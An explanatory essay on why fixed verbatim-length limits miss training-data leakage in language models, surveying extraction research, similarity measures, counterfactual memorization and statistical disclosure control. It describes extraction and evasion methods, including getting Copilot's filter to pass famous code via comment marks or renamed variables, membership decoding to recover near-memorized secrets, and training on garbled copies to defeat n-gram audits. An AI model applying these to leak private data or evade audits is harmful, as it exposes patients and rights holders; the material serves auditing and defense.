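Suppose a model reproduces a 200-token passage but gets every 40th token wrong. The output matches 97.5 percent of the original, but its longest unbroken run is 39 tokens. It therefore passes a 50-token limit on word-for-word copying, although a reader who knew the passage would recognize it at once.

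The length of the passage makes no difference. If a rule forbids runs longer than L tokens, one wrong token in every L + 1 is enough to pass, so the share of a text that a model can copy without breaking the rule is

L ÷ (L + 1)

If a limit allows a model to copy at most L tokens in a row, the model can still reproduce L out of every L + 1 tokens of a text. For L = 50 that is 98 percent, so a model could output a 100,000-token novel with about 1,960 wrong tokens and never break the limit. Lowering the limit reduces this share slowly, to 95 percent at L = 20 and 91 percent at L = 10.

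Models produce near-copies without any attempt to evade a test. In their study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B 50-token prompts from *The Great Gatsby* and allowed up to five edits in the next 50 tokens. They found 4,324 extractable passages, 1,606 of which counted only because edits were allowed. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the chance of an exact copy was zero, because at least one correct token fell outside the 40 that could be sampled. The chance of a near-copy still averaged 8.6 percent across the 1,606 passages. Many of the edits were trivial, such as a stray space after the dash in "money—that". Llama 2 70B would fail a 50-token limit anyway, because it can reproduce the other 2,718 passages exactly, but an exact-match test would miss more than a third of the extractable passages.

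### Filters that block exact copies

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter far stricter than a 50-token limit and still found leakage. Their filter, MemFree, prevents a model from generating any ten-token sequence in a stored set taken from the training data. Before each new token, it checks whether that token would complete a stored sequence and, if so, rules it out. In the experiments, the researchers stored only sequences that occur at least ten times in the Pile, the training set of the GPT-Neo models they tested, because models memorize repeated text most readily.

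The filter made the outputs much less similar to the training text. In some cases, though, the model changed about every tenth token and copied the rest. Many of these outputs were lists of numbers. A rule that allows runs of nine copied tokens still lets 90 percent of a text match.

GitHub Copilot's filter, with its limit of about 150 characters, was easier to get past. Copilot did not complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake* when the researchers typed its opening, but it did when they put a Python comment mark in front of each line or translated the variable names into French. Sometimes Copilot's output passed the filter without these tricks, because the model had changed a capital letter, altered the spacing or made a small error. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, two large models of the time, often continued famous speeches, licences and song lyrics from prompts in lower case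 or with double spaces.

These models are old, but using newer ones does not fix the weakness, which comes from exact matching. Ippolito and colleagues expected it to get worse as models improve, because nobody can list every change of style in advance. BloomScrub, the certified filter from Zhang and colleagues, has the same limitation because its guarantee covers only verbatim quotations.

### Passages a model almost remembers

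If a model gets one token wrong, an attacker may still be able to recover the rest. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, take the last n tokens of a training passage and count the number, k, that are not the model's first choice when it has all the true text before them. Greedy decoding reproduces the ending when k is 0, and needs a single correction when k is 1. In their example, the training text reads "Alice's ID is 123 456 789", and a model prompted with everything through 456 continues with 666, so the standard test finds no leak. But if the attacker replaces the first 6 with a 7, the model supplies the 89.

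Chen and Shokri tested Pythia 6.9B on the ten-token endings of 7,000 training passages, 1,000 from each of seven kinds of text. The model got all ten tokens right for 10.5 percent of the passages and missed one or two for another 18.7 percent. They call the remaining 89.5 percent partially memorized. That label is too broad because it includes endings in which the model missed five or more tokens. Any competent model will correctly guess some of the next words in ordinary English, and a count of misses cannot distinguish those guesses from memory.

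Their attack, membership decoding, tries to correct the misses with the help of a second, much smaller model that has memorized less. At each step it takes the 20 tokens that the target model considers most likely and gives each one a score:

score = 2p ÷ (1.5q + 0.5)

Here p is the target model's probability for a token and q is the small model's. The attack picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the target model gives a common word a probability of 0.45 and the true token 0.40, while the small model gives them 0.50 and 0.05. Greedy decoding picks the common word. Membership decoding scores the common word at 0.72 and the true token at 1.39, so it picks the true token.

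On average across the seven kinds of text, the attack recovered 9.1 percent of the endings with one miss and 0.2 percent of those with two. Greedy decoding, by definition, recovers none of these. The attack also failed to recover about 13 percent of the endings that greedy decoding gets right, so an attacker would want to use both methods. The attack needs token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. For Pythia 2.8B, longer endings were only slightly harder to recover: the attack recovered 6.6 percent of the 10-token endings with one miss and 6.0 percent of the 50-token ones. An exact-match test would have reported no extraction in the 50-token cases.

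### Paraphrase, translation and plot

Larger changes can leave no matching run of tokens. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a paper on reducing copyright risk, gives the example of a user who asks for the first chapter of *Harry Potter* in Spanish. A faithful translation would share almost no tokens with the English original except names.

The evidence that models carry memorized text across languages is indirect. For *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated passages from 20 English novels into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no published translations of the books. GPT-4o named the correct book and author for 69.4 percent of the passages and filled in a missing character's name for 6.3 percent. The model could therefore link text in one language to a book it had probably learned in another, but recognizing a book is much easier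 than reciting it. The researchers did not ask models to continue passages in the six languages because they had no clear reference text. An auditor applying a length limit to translations would have the same problem.

A story can also follow a novel closely without sharing a sentence with it. US copyright law has long covered this kind of copying. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), the court explained that protection cannot stop at the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure such copying. They gave models a story opening based on an event from one of 118 copyrighted novels and asked for an original story. Then they counted how many of the novel's main events and characters appeared in the model's story.

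The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used more than three of a novel's characters in 4.5 percent of its stories, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 15.6 percent. The larger model also repeated plots more often. MemFree, the ten-token filter, reduced literal copying but did not reduce copying of plots and characters. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, literal copying fell while copying of plots and characters rose, so a developer that tracked only exact matches would have seen an improvement. A model can learn a famous plot from reviews and study guides, though, so a borrowed plot is weaker evidence of memorizing the novel itself than a copied page is.

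*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) extends the comparison to style. Its framework uses a language model to grade how similar two texts are on features such as narrative voice, character and plot, and to check for legal exceptions such as parody and quotation. Scharrenberg and Sun fine-tuned small Llama 3.2 models on translated historical Dutch literature, and similarity rose on every feature relevant to infringement. A technique meant to make the models forget the books lowered the scores but left detectable traces. The models already showed some similarity before they were trained on the books, so part of any score reflects ordinary literary convention. They also say that legal experts still have to establish how the scores relate to infringement.

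How much these looser kinds of copying matter depends on what the rule is meant to protect. Copyright generally does not protect facts, so an overlap of events is rarely an issue for news articles, as *Anchored Decoding* points out. Confidentiality can cover facts, so a model that paraphrases a company's unpublished merger plan still reveals what the company wanted to keep secret.

### Other measures of similarity

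Several measures tolerate changes better than the longest run does. The table applies them to the 200-token passage with every 40th token wrong.

| Measure | What it counts | Result for the example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run | Longest unbroken stretch of identical tokens | 39 tokens | One changed token restarts the count |
| Hamming distance | Positions at which the two texts differ | 5 | One added or missing token shifts all the text after it |
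| Edit distance (Levenshtein) | Fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other | 5, a similarity of 0.975 | Reordered text looks new, and so does a short copy in a long answer |
| Longest common subsequence | Most tokens that appear in the same order in both, with gaps allowed | 195, a similarity of 0.975 | Long unrelated texts share many common words in the same order |
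| Embedding similarity | Closeness of meaning, as a neural network represents it | Probably close to 1 | Different names or numbers can score as nearly the same |

Edit distance and longest common subsequence both handle the example well, but they can fail where the longest run succeeds. Suppose the model reproduces the passage exactly, except that it outputs the second half before the first. The edit distance is then about 200, roughly the same as for an unrelated text, and the longest common subsequence falls to about 100 tokens. The longest run is also 100 tokens, so the copy exceeds a 50-token limit. Edit distance can also miss a copy inside a long answer. If a model copies a 60-token paragraph in the middle of a 1,000-token answer, the answer is 940 edits away from the paragraph, a similarity of only 0.06. A tester can avoid this by comparing the paragraph with each part of the answer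 separately, though this takes more computation.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to search for leaks of the questions and answers that developers use to train a model after its initial training. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn, then searched the published training data for the closest example to each output. With edit distance and the usual cut-off of 0.9, they found almost no memorization. They estimate conservatively that such string matching missed at least nine tenths of the data they could extract.

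An example from Barbero and colleagues shows both the strength and the weakness of embeddings. The model generated a multiple-choice arithmetic problem that matched a training problem except for small changes in wording and four of the five answer options. The embedding similarity was 0.986 and the edit similarity was 0.699. They argue that any reasonable person would call this memorized, which is fair for a maths problem. But if the answer options had been bank account numbers, a score of 0.986 would have indicated a leak even though four of the five numbers were wrong.

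The measures agree when the changes are small. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports embedding similarities of 96.4 to 99.7 percent for outputs that met its near-verbatim criterion. The measures differ on heavier rewriting, where the cut-off matters most and has the least support. Ippolito and colleagues counted outputs scoring above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared short phrases, as memorized, and found up to twice as much memorization as exact matching did. They chose 0.75 by reading examples and warned that it could count too much or too little. Barbero and colleagues also chose their embedding cut-off of 0.95 by hand. A looser cut-off catches more altered copies, but also more text that a model could produce without having seen the original. Cooper and colleagues therefore set theirs by testing the model on comparable text from outside the training data.

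### Secrets shorter than any limit

A phone number is a handful of tokens long, and a diagnosis can be one or two. Both are far shorter than the 20, 32 or 50 tokens that testers usually require for a match. A model could give out every phone number in its training data, one per answer, and still pass a 50-token test.

Lowering the limit to the length of a phone number would fail every model, whether or not it had leaked anything private, because at four or five tokens almost any English sentence matches something in a large training set. The number of tokens also has little to do with how sensitive a secret is. Min-entropy, a measure in bits of how hard a secret is to guess in one attempt, is closer to what matters, but it does not measure harm either. Whether a named person has HIV carries at most one bit of min-entropy, yet revealing it can do harm, and so can a wrong guess. To show that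 a model leaks the answer, a tester has to show that the model does better than someone guessing from public information.

### What a model trained on medical notes reveals

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, ran that kind of test. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients from 192 small US family practices. Then they asked it to write a clinical note about a particular patient, varying how much the attacker already knew. At the lowest level, the attacker knew only what acquaintances might know, such as age, occupation and marital status. Higher levels added the patient's name and some of their medication. At the fourth level, the attacker had the kind of information found on an appointment reminder: name, date of birth, date of the last visit, doctor and practice. The highest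 levels added part of the patient's latest note.

The researchers looked for six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, bipolar disorder and a past abortion. They removed clues to the diagnosis from the prompt, or left out the patient if the notes in the prompt mentioned it. A second language model then checked whether each generated note disclosed the diagnosis, in any wording. The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a test ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

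| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Mean of six diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Public facts and name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Public facts, name and some medication | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Details of the last appointment | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Appointment details and reason for the visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| All of that and the history of the illness | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

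A model might infer a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex without having memorized anything. To rule this out, Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same test on matched patients whose notes were not in the training data. Given only public facts, the model did no better on the patients in its training data than on the matched patients. Given appointment details, its AUROC was higher for the training patients, by 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. Most of the model's success with those details therefore came from its training data.

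The scores cover only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, on average about a third of the notes for abortion and HIV. Notes written from appointment details were always right when they said a patient had HIV. But nearly half of the patients in that test had HIV, compared with 0.9 percent of patients in the training data, and false alarms would make up a larger share of the results in a group with a more typical HIV rate.

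Ronaghi and colleagues also measured word-for-word copying, as the share of each generated note that fell inside a 30-token match with the patient's own records. This share rose from 4.8 percent with public facts to 85.6 percent at the highest level of knowledge. The model copied the most text at that level, but the mean AUROC was slightly lower than with appointment details alone, so one kind of leakage can increase while the other decreases. The study does not show that a model can pass a 50-token limit and still reveal diagnoses, because this model would almost certainly fail that limit.

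Exact matching also made some of the copying look worse than it was. With appointment details, 36 percent of the copied tokens were template text, such as section headings and stock lists of symptoms the patient does not have. Other patients' notes also contained 45 percent of the copied stretches, and 4.9 percent appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. A 30-token limit would flag this boilerplate but miss a short sentence saying that a named patient has HIV.

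The rates may not carry over to other medical models. The researchers chose only patients with at least one of the six diagnoses, left identifying details in the notes, and tested the model without the further training that chatbots receive. They present the result as evidence that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how common they are.

### Names that the task never needed

Fine-tuning data often contain personal details irrelevant to the task. A hospital might train a model to write follow-up plans from discharge letters that include the patient's name. The plans don't include the name, so the model never has to output it, and a developer might assume that the model will not learn it. Szep, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this assumption by prompting fine-tuned models with the 50 tokens before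 a name to see whether they supplied it.

On artificial financial documents in seven languages, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B recovered between 6.9 percent of the names, in Swedish, and 10.8 percent, in Spanish. The original model recovered 3,402 names and the fine-tuned one 3,601, so most of the successes did not depend on the fine-tuning data. On 26,306 real discharge letters from a German hospital, greedy decoding recovered a single name both before and after fine-tuning.

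The attack worked better when the researchers also gave the model the first letter of the name. With this hint, the number of hits on the hospital letters rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, although both models recovered only 15 different names. The fine-tuned model also gave the patients' real names a much higher probability than the original model did, even though it almost never produced them under greedy decoding. A test of the output alone would miss this change, but an auditor with access to token probabilities could see it.

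Larger models recovered more names before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number. Szep and colleagues also tried four ways to reduce the leakage, including differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect training. The most effective one reduced direct extraction by only about 40 percent.

In the artificial-secret experiments by Noor and colleagues, identifiers repeated more often were easier to recover. But in the hospital letters, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the model produced it. Although names in the letterheads were among the most frequent, the model memorized them only when the researchers trained it with a learning rate about ten times higher. An auditor who tests only the most repeated names in a dataset could therefore miss the ones that leak.

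## When is a long match not a leak?

A length limit also raises false alarms. A model that recites a software licence, writes out a multiplication table or continues a list of dates can produce a match much longer than 50 tokens without revealing anything about anyone. Most of the template text that Ronaghi and colleagues found in copied clinical notes was harmless for the same reason.

In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) examined passages that earlier researchers had counted as memorized by Pythia 1B. Their examples include filler Latin, consecutive dates, numbered variable names, a passage from the Acts of the Apostles and the header of a software licence. They sorted these into predictable patterns and text that appears all over the internet, and concluded that neither kind contains sensitive personal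 information. The licence header is a borderline case because it includes a programmer's name and email address. The address is hardly secret, since it appears in a public copyright notice, but a rule that exempted all common text would also exempt an address that had spread against its owner's wishes.

A match can also come from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and it repeated both sets at the same rate. They also searched automatically for a prompt that would make Llama 2 13B produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. They found a 22-token prompt that gave the remark's 23 tokens an average probability above 0.9, but the prompt contained some of the remark's own words. An auditor who uses optimized prompts therefore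 needs a control such as Dang and Mohaisen's altered quotations.

### Text that survives its own removal

One way to test whether a model produces a passage because it was in the training data is to remove the passage and retrain. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained GPT-2-style models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch, each on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the cases in which it completed the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 documents.

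Researchers deleted every exact copy of a set of 50-token sequences from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed up to 40 percent of the deleted sequences word for word.

Many of the survivors came from templates. One genealogy site publishes a page for each surname, with the same questions about the family's origins and coat of arms. A model trained without the McSweeney page can learn the questions from other families' pages and copy "McSweeney" from the prompt. Other survivors were citations to study guides, a definition of dyslexia and a version of the Declaration of Independence. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text similar to a few randomly chosen survivors, and each time they found near-duplicates that the exact filter had missed.

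They then tried a stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of training text that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence. The share of survivors fell to about 1 percent, mostly alphabets, counting and repeated headings. The filter also removed about 31 percent of the training data, a loss few developers would accept. The answers in these experiments were 25 tokens long, so the 40 percent is not a false-alarm rate for the usual 50-token limit.

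Cooper and colleagues object that a model trained on near-copies of a passage has seen its content, so completing the passage still counts as memorization. Liu and colleagues call many of the survivors de facto members of the training set, so the two groups disagree more about what to call memorization than about the facts. Either way, a match does not show which document the model learned the text from, or whether deleting that document would have made any difference.

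### Training on a text that the data do not contain

Developers usually decide whether a passage was in the training data by checking whether the two share n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could get around this test. They chose three texts of about 250 tokens each, too recent for the models to have seen: part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a social media post about tokenization and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They then fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on up to 2,000 garbled copies of each text.

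They garbled the texts in three ways. Cutting a text into short chunks padded with random tokens mostly failed to teach it to the models. Flipping letters between upper and lower case generally worked. Replacing some tokens with random ones worked so well that the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, learned to complete its target text word for word from copies in which every other token was random. Larger models generally learned the texts more successfully, and in some settings learning took only a few dozen training steps.

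A developer that trains on garbled copies of a novel in this way can truthfully report that the training data contain no 50-token run from the book. A test that counts only matches with the training data would then miss whole pages that the model recites. The experiment also exposes a weakness in the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of training. A model trained on several copies with gaps in different places can fill each gap from another copy.

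Liu and colleagues built these datasets on purpose and found nothing as striking in ordinary web data, but they note that excerpts and careless transcripts alter text in similar ways.

### With the record and without it

Counterfactual memorization compares two models instead of two texts. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training document x as

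mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

The score for a document x is the share of its tokens that a model predicts correctly given the true preceding text. A model can score well because it memorized the document or because it learned to predict similar text from the rest of the data. Subtracting the score of models that never saw the document removes the second effect.

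Suppose a training set contains a single message that gives Marta Lindqvist's four-digit door code. Model A trains on the whole set, and model B trains on the same set without the message. Both then receive the words that come before the code. Model A gives the correct code a probability of 0.60, while model B gives it 0.0001, the same as a blind guess among 10,000 codes. Nearly all of the probability that model A gives the code therefore comes from the message.

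Removing one copy of a 60-token licence paragraph from the training data changes almost nothing when the paragraph also appears in thousands of other files.

| Text | Probability from model A (with it) | Probability from model B (without it) | Difference | Result under a 50-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door code | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.5999 | Pass |
| One copy of a licence paragraph | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | Fail |

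The difference between the two models' probabilities can understate a leak. If model A gave the door code a probability of 0.01, the difference would be less than one percentage point. But model A would still be 100 times as likely as model B to produce the code, and an attacker who drew 100 samples would have a 63 percent chance of seeing it. An auditor should report the ratio of the probabilities as well as the difference.

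Zhang and colleagues applied their definition to about two million news articles. Automated stock-market reports that differed only in the company and the prices scored about 0.04, while a story about a Texas school suspending a student scored 0.28. Among articles with near-duplicates, scores tended to fall as the number of copies rose, whereas extraction tests tend to recover text more often when it has more copies.

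This treatment of copies can miss private information that appears in several documents. If five clinical notes mention a patient's diagnosis, removing one leaves four, so each note may score close to zero even though the model has learned the diagnosis from them. To measure the patient's exposure, a tester would have to remove all five. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that grade chatbot answers, similarly holds out one user's data at a time.

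### The cost of retraining

A single pair of models is rarely enough, because chance in training can make two models trained on the same data differ by more than the effect of one document. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to test every document. These models had about 112 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. In the study of reward models, the researchers could hold out each item only five times, and they warn that their estimates may be noisy.

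*TRAP* (2026) describes a design that takes less compute because it trains only two models, each on one half of the data, so every record is in one model's training data but not the other's. Comparing the two models is correct on average, but the result for any single record depends heavily on chance.

A developer can avoid retraining by using a model that someone else trained on different data. Ghosh and colleagues took 10,000 strings that Pythia 1B had memorized and tested them on OLMo 1B, which has a different training set. OLMo 1B reproduced 52.39 percent of them with at least 90 percent accuracy. They infer that these strings are predictable from context, but that doesn't hold for all of them. OLMo 1B also completed the passage from Acts perfectly, probably because its own training data included the Bible. The same comparison would make a pirated novel look predictable if both developers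 had trained on it.

Another option is to compare with text that the model has not seen, as Cooper and colleagues did first for Wikipedia passages and then for whole books. They paired books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. In each later book, they found the 50-token passage to which the model gave the highest probability, and used that probability as the cut-off for the earlier book. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. A baseline can therefore also uncover memorization that an extraction test would miss. For another thriller, *Killer Instinct*, a single passage cleared the cut-off.

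Text that a model has never seen is hard to find, because even new documents can quote old ones. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, one of the newer books, quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so Cooper and colleagues had to remove such passages before setting the cut-off. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a search of 8.3 tebibytes of training data for overlaps of 40 words or more with supposedly unseen documents. The search found 156 documents that had to be removed, and shorter or paraphrased overlaps may remain.

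### Prompting with the wrong beginning

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, need neither a second model nor unseen text. Like Maricato's mismatched-prefix control, their method checks whether a passage's ending depends on its own beginning. They count a passage with beginning p and ending s as memorized only if

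P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) ÷ P(s) > n

P(s | p) is the probability the model gives an ending after its true beginning, and P(s) is the average probability it gives that ending after 5,000 beginnings drawn at random from the training data. Suppose P(s | p) is 0.3. If P(s) is 0.1, the ratio P(s | p)/P(s) is 3 and the ending is merely common. If P(s) is 0.0001, the ratio is 3,000 and the ending is specific to that passage.

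The researchers tested OPT and Llama, two families of open models. In the largest model in each family, 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that would count as memorized under an ordinary extraction test failed the new test. The share was highest for endings that were four-token names, many of them of politicians, celebrities and countries.

They also tested 1,000 passages from a standard benchmark of 15,000 compiled for a 2023 data extraction contest. Each passage has a 50-token beginning and a 50-token ending and occurs only once in the Pile. But about 40 percent were common in nature, so a passage can be unique in a training set and still be a poor test of memorization.

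The evidence that this method can replace retraining is thin. Tiwari and colleagues compared it with counterfactual memorization on 50 passages, training a separate small model without each passage, and found a correlation of 0.71. They set the cut-off n by averaging the ratio over stock phrases such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon". Setting it this way does not guarantee any particular error rate.

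The published examples also include mistakes in both directions. The low-scoring endings, which the method treats as common, include a fictional scene in which a woman named Emma asks a ship's purser for work. The prose is ordinary, but copyright may well protect it. The high-scoring endings include a shop's refund policy. Boilerplate can score high because the second paragraph of a licence hardly ever follows anything except the first, so its probability after a random beginning is low. The method therefore works better on common names and phrases than on the licences and forms that most often exceed a length limit.

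### What a baseline adds to a threshold

A baseline sets a separate cut-off for each text, which can reverse the result of a fixed cut-off. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on artificial languages, one with highly varied strings and one full of repetition. A fixed cut-off on the model's error flagged no strings in the varied language and nearly all in the repetitive one. When they compared models trained with and without each string, nearly every string in the varied language counted as memorized, but only some in the repetitive language did.

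An auditor could keep the 50-token limit as a first screen and run a comparison only on the passages that exceed it. This would remove many false alarms with modest extra work, since few passages need checking. It would still miss leaked door codes and diagnoses, which are too short to reach the comparison.

The auditor would still have to decide which texts matter. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) discusses the idea that text found in many works is generic and has little copyright protection. This is reasonable for stock phrases, but thousands of websites reprint the lyrics of hit songs that are still under copyright. A high counterfactual score also doesn't mean that a text is private. One of the highest-scoring documents that Zhang and colleagues list, at 0.58, is a recipe for pork and wonton soup.

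## How do statistical offices use thresholds to prevent disclosure?

An auditor who finds a long match still has to judge whether it exposes anyone. Statistical offices have made similar judgements for decades because they compile their tables from confidential answers. Their methods, called statistical disclosure control, also rely on numerical limits, mainly a minimum count, which is the smallest number of people or firms that a published figure may be based on. *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for British government statisticians, defines a disclosure as someone learning something new about another person or organisation from released data. No method removes that risk entirely, so statisticians aim to make it acceptably low while keeping the figures useful.

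### Minimum counts and dominant firms

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from business statistics to explain why a published total needs at least three contributors. If a sector has only two companies and an office publishes their combined turnover of £1,000,000, Company A can subtract its own £400,000 and learn that Company B's turnover was £600,000. With three companies, A can work out only what the other two earned together. A minimum of three therefore prevents any contributor from working out another's figure, as long as no two of them pool theirs.

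Most offices and research facilities use a higher number. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, traces the use of ten to a secure research facility at the UK's Office for National Statistics, which raised its minimum from three to ten in 2003. Simulations, since lost, had suggested that the risk became negligible once the minimum passed five or six. Ten looked safe, and researchers accepted it. Ritchie finds no statistical argument for any number above three and concludes that organisations use ten because others do. The 50-token limit has a firmer basis in the measurements by Nasr and colleagues, but they were trying to avoid false alarms, while offices set a minimum count to protect people.

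Even a sufficient count can fail when one contributor dwarfs the others. Suppose five firms in a sector have turnovers of £800, £150, £20, £15 and £5 million, and an office publishes the total of £990 million. The second-largest firm subtracts its own £150 million and gets £840 million, which is within 5 percent of its rival's true figure. Offices therefore add a dominance rule. One version, the p% rule, lets an office publish a total T only if

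T − (x₁ + … + xₘ) ≥ (p ÷ 100) × x₁

where x₁ to xₘ are the m largest contributions. With m = 2 and p = 10, the left side is £40 million and the right side £80 million, so the office must withhold the total. Statistics Iceland has guidance with another version, which flags a total when its largest few contributors make up more than a set share of it.

The British guidance recommends first merging categories until every cell is safe. If users need the detail, the office can suppress the unsafe cell by replacing its value with a symbol. It usually has to suppress other cells too, because a reader could otherwise work out the missing value from the row and column totals. Rounding is another option. Offices keep the values of p, m and the minimum count for business tables confidential, since knowing them would help an outsider narrow down a hidden figure.

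### Trained checkers

Researchers often need more detail than published tables provide, so many countries let them analyse confidential records inside secure facilities, where staff check every result before it leaves. These facilities commonly follow the Five Safes, a framework that Ritchie devised in about 2006 for assessing whether the data, people, projects, settings and outputs are safe. Minimum counts are part of the check on outputs. The other four checks limit who can try to identify someone and what they can use. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot control who uses them, so an extraction threshold would have to provide protection that a secure facility gets from several checks together.

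Some facilities apply the minimum count as a fixed rule. They release a table if every cell meets it and withhold the table otherwise. According to *Quantitative Data*, an online guide to output checking, fixed rules give consistent results, which suits offices that produce the same tables repeatedly. Most major secure research environments in British social science and public health instead use principles-based checking, which treats the minimum count as a rule of thumb. A researcher may ask to release a result that breaks it, but must show that the result is important and reveals nothing about anyone. Such requests must be exceptional, and a trained checker makes the final decision.

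A checker may also have reason to release a count below the threshold or withhold a result that meets it. Offices often release counts of two or three for rare cancers across the whole UK, because without further detail it is almost impossible to work out who the patients are. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the body that brings together the EU's data protection authorities, give an example of a staff survey that reveals too much whatever the size of the team. A manager who learns that the whole team took part and that nobody scored the company culture above 3 out of 5 knows that every member is critical. Griffiths and colleagues warn that fixed rules can create a false sense of security because they let such results through.

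Judgement is slower and requires training, and experts can disagree. Griffiths and colleagues describe a case from 2011 in which the UK Department of Health refused to publish small counts of late abortions, arguing that people could identify the women. The High Court ordered the department to publish the counts.

### One salary from two totals

The EDPB guidelines also show how two harmless-looking totals can reveal one person's pay. A company publishes that it pays its engineers €550,000 a year in total. An internal report states that the company has six engineers, that five of them make up the Product Engineering team, and that the team's salaries come to €480,000. Anyone who has both documents can work out what the sixth engineer earns:

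€550,000 − €480,000 = €70,000

The first total covers six people and the second covers five, so both pass a minimum count of five. A minimum of ten would block these two totals, but the same subtraction works with eleven engineers and a team of ten. For any minimum n, subtracting the total for n people from the total for those n people and one more reveals the extra person's figure. In the guidelines, anonymity fails only for those who can obtain the internal report, or for everyone if the report is public.

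Statisticians call this differencing. It often happens by accident. If one table groups children as 0–4 and 5–9 and another groups them as 0–5 and 6–10, a reader can subtract one from the other to get figures for the five-year-olds. Offices can prevent this by using the same categories every time. Differences between populations are harder to avoid, as an example from Ritchie shows:

| Age | Rural residents (published) | Rural homeowners (published) | Non-homeowners (by subtraction) |
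|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 55–59 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| 60–64 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 65+ | 14 | 11 | 3 |

Every published count is above ten, but the subtraction isolates a single person aged 50–54 and shows that everyone aged 60–64 owns their home. Ritchie calculates that only a minimum of 35 would prevent counts of one and two from appearing when a reader compares the full versions of these two tables, and a limit that high would remove most of the tables' content.

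Ritchie points out that differencing has no theoretical solution. For any table, there is another that differs from it by one person, and someone might assemble that second table from several others. To prove that a table is safe, an office would have to know every other table that anyone has produced or will produce from the same data. Offices that plan their publications in advance can check the likely combinations, but this is harder for research facilities because each researcher requests different tables.

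A higher minimum count can make disclosure more likely. Suppose an office withholds counts below five and leaves them out of the row totals. If one table shows 40 people aged 60–64 and another, with a small group withheld, shows 36, the reader knows that the group has four members. With a minimum of three, the office would have published that count. In Ritchie's simulations of this situation with 5,000 people, readers could never recover a withheld count with a minimum of three, but they could in half of the runs with a minimum of 30. With only 500 people, though, a higher minimum protected the smallest groups, and the share of runs that revealed no count of one or two rose from 22 percent with a minimum of three to 93 percent with a minimum of 30. The best minimum therefore depends on the size of the dataset and on what the office is trying to hide.

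### Rebuilding the 2010 US census

With enough tables, a reader can sometimes recover whole records. Suppose an office reports that two women and one man live on a block, that the residents' mean age is 40 and their median age is 30, and that the women's mean age is 28. The three ages add up to 120 and the women's ages to 56, so the man is 64. Since he is the oldest, the median age is that of the older woman, so she is 30 and the other woman is 26.

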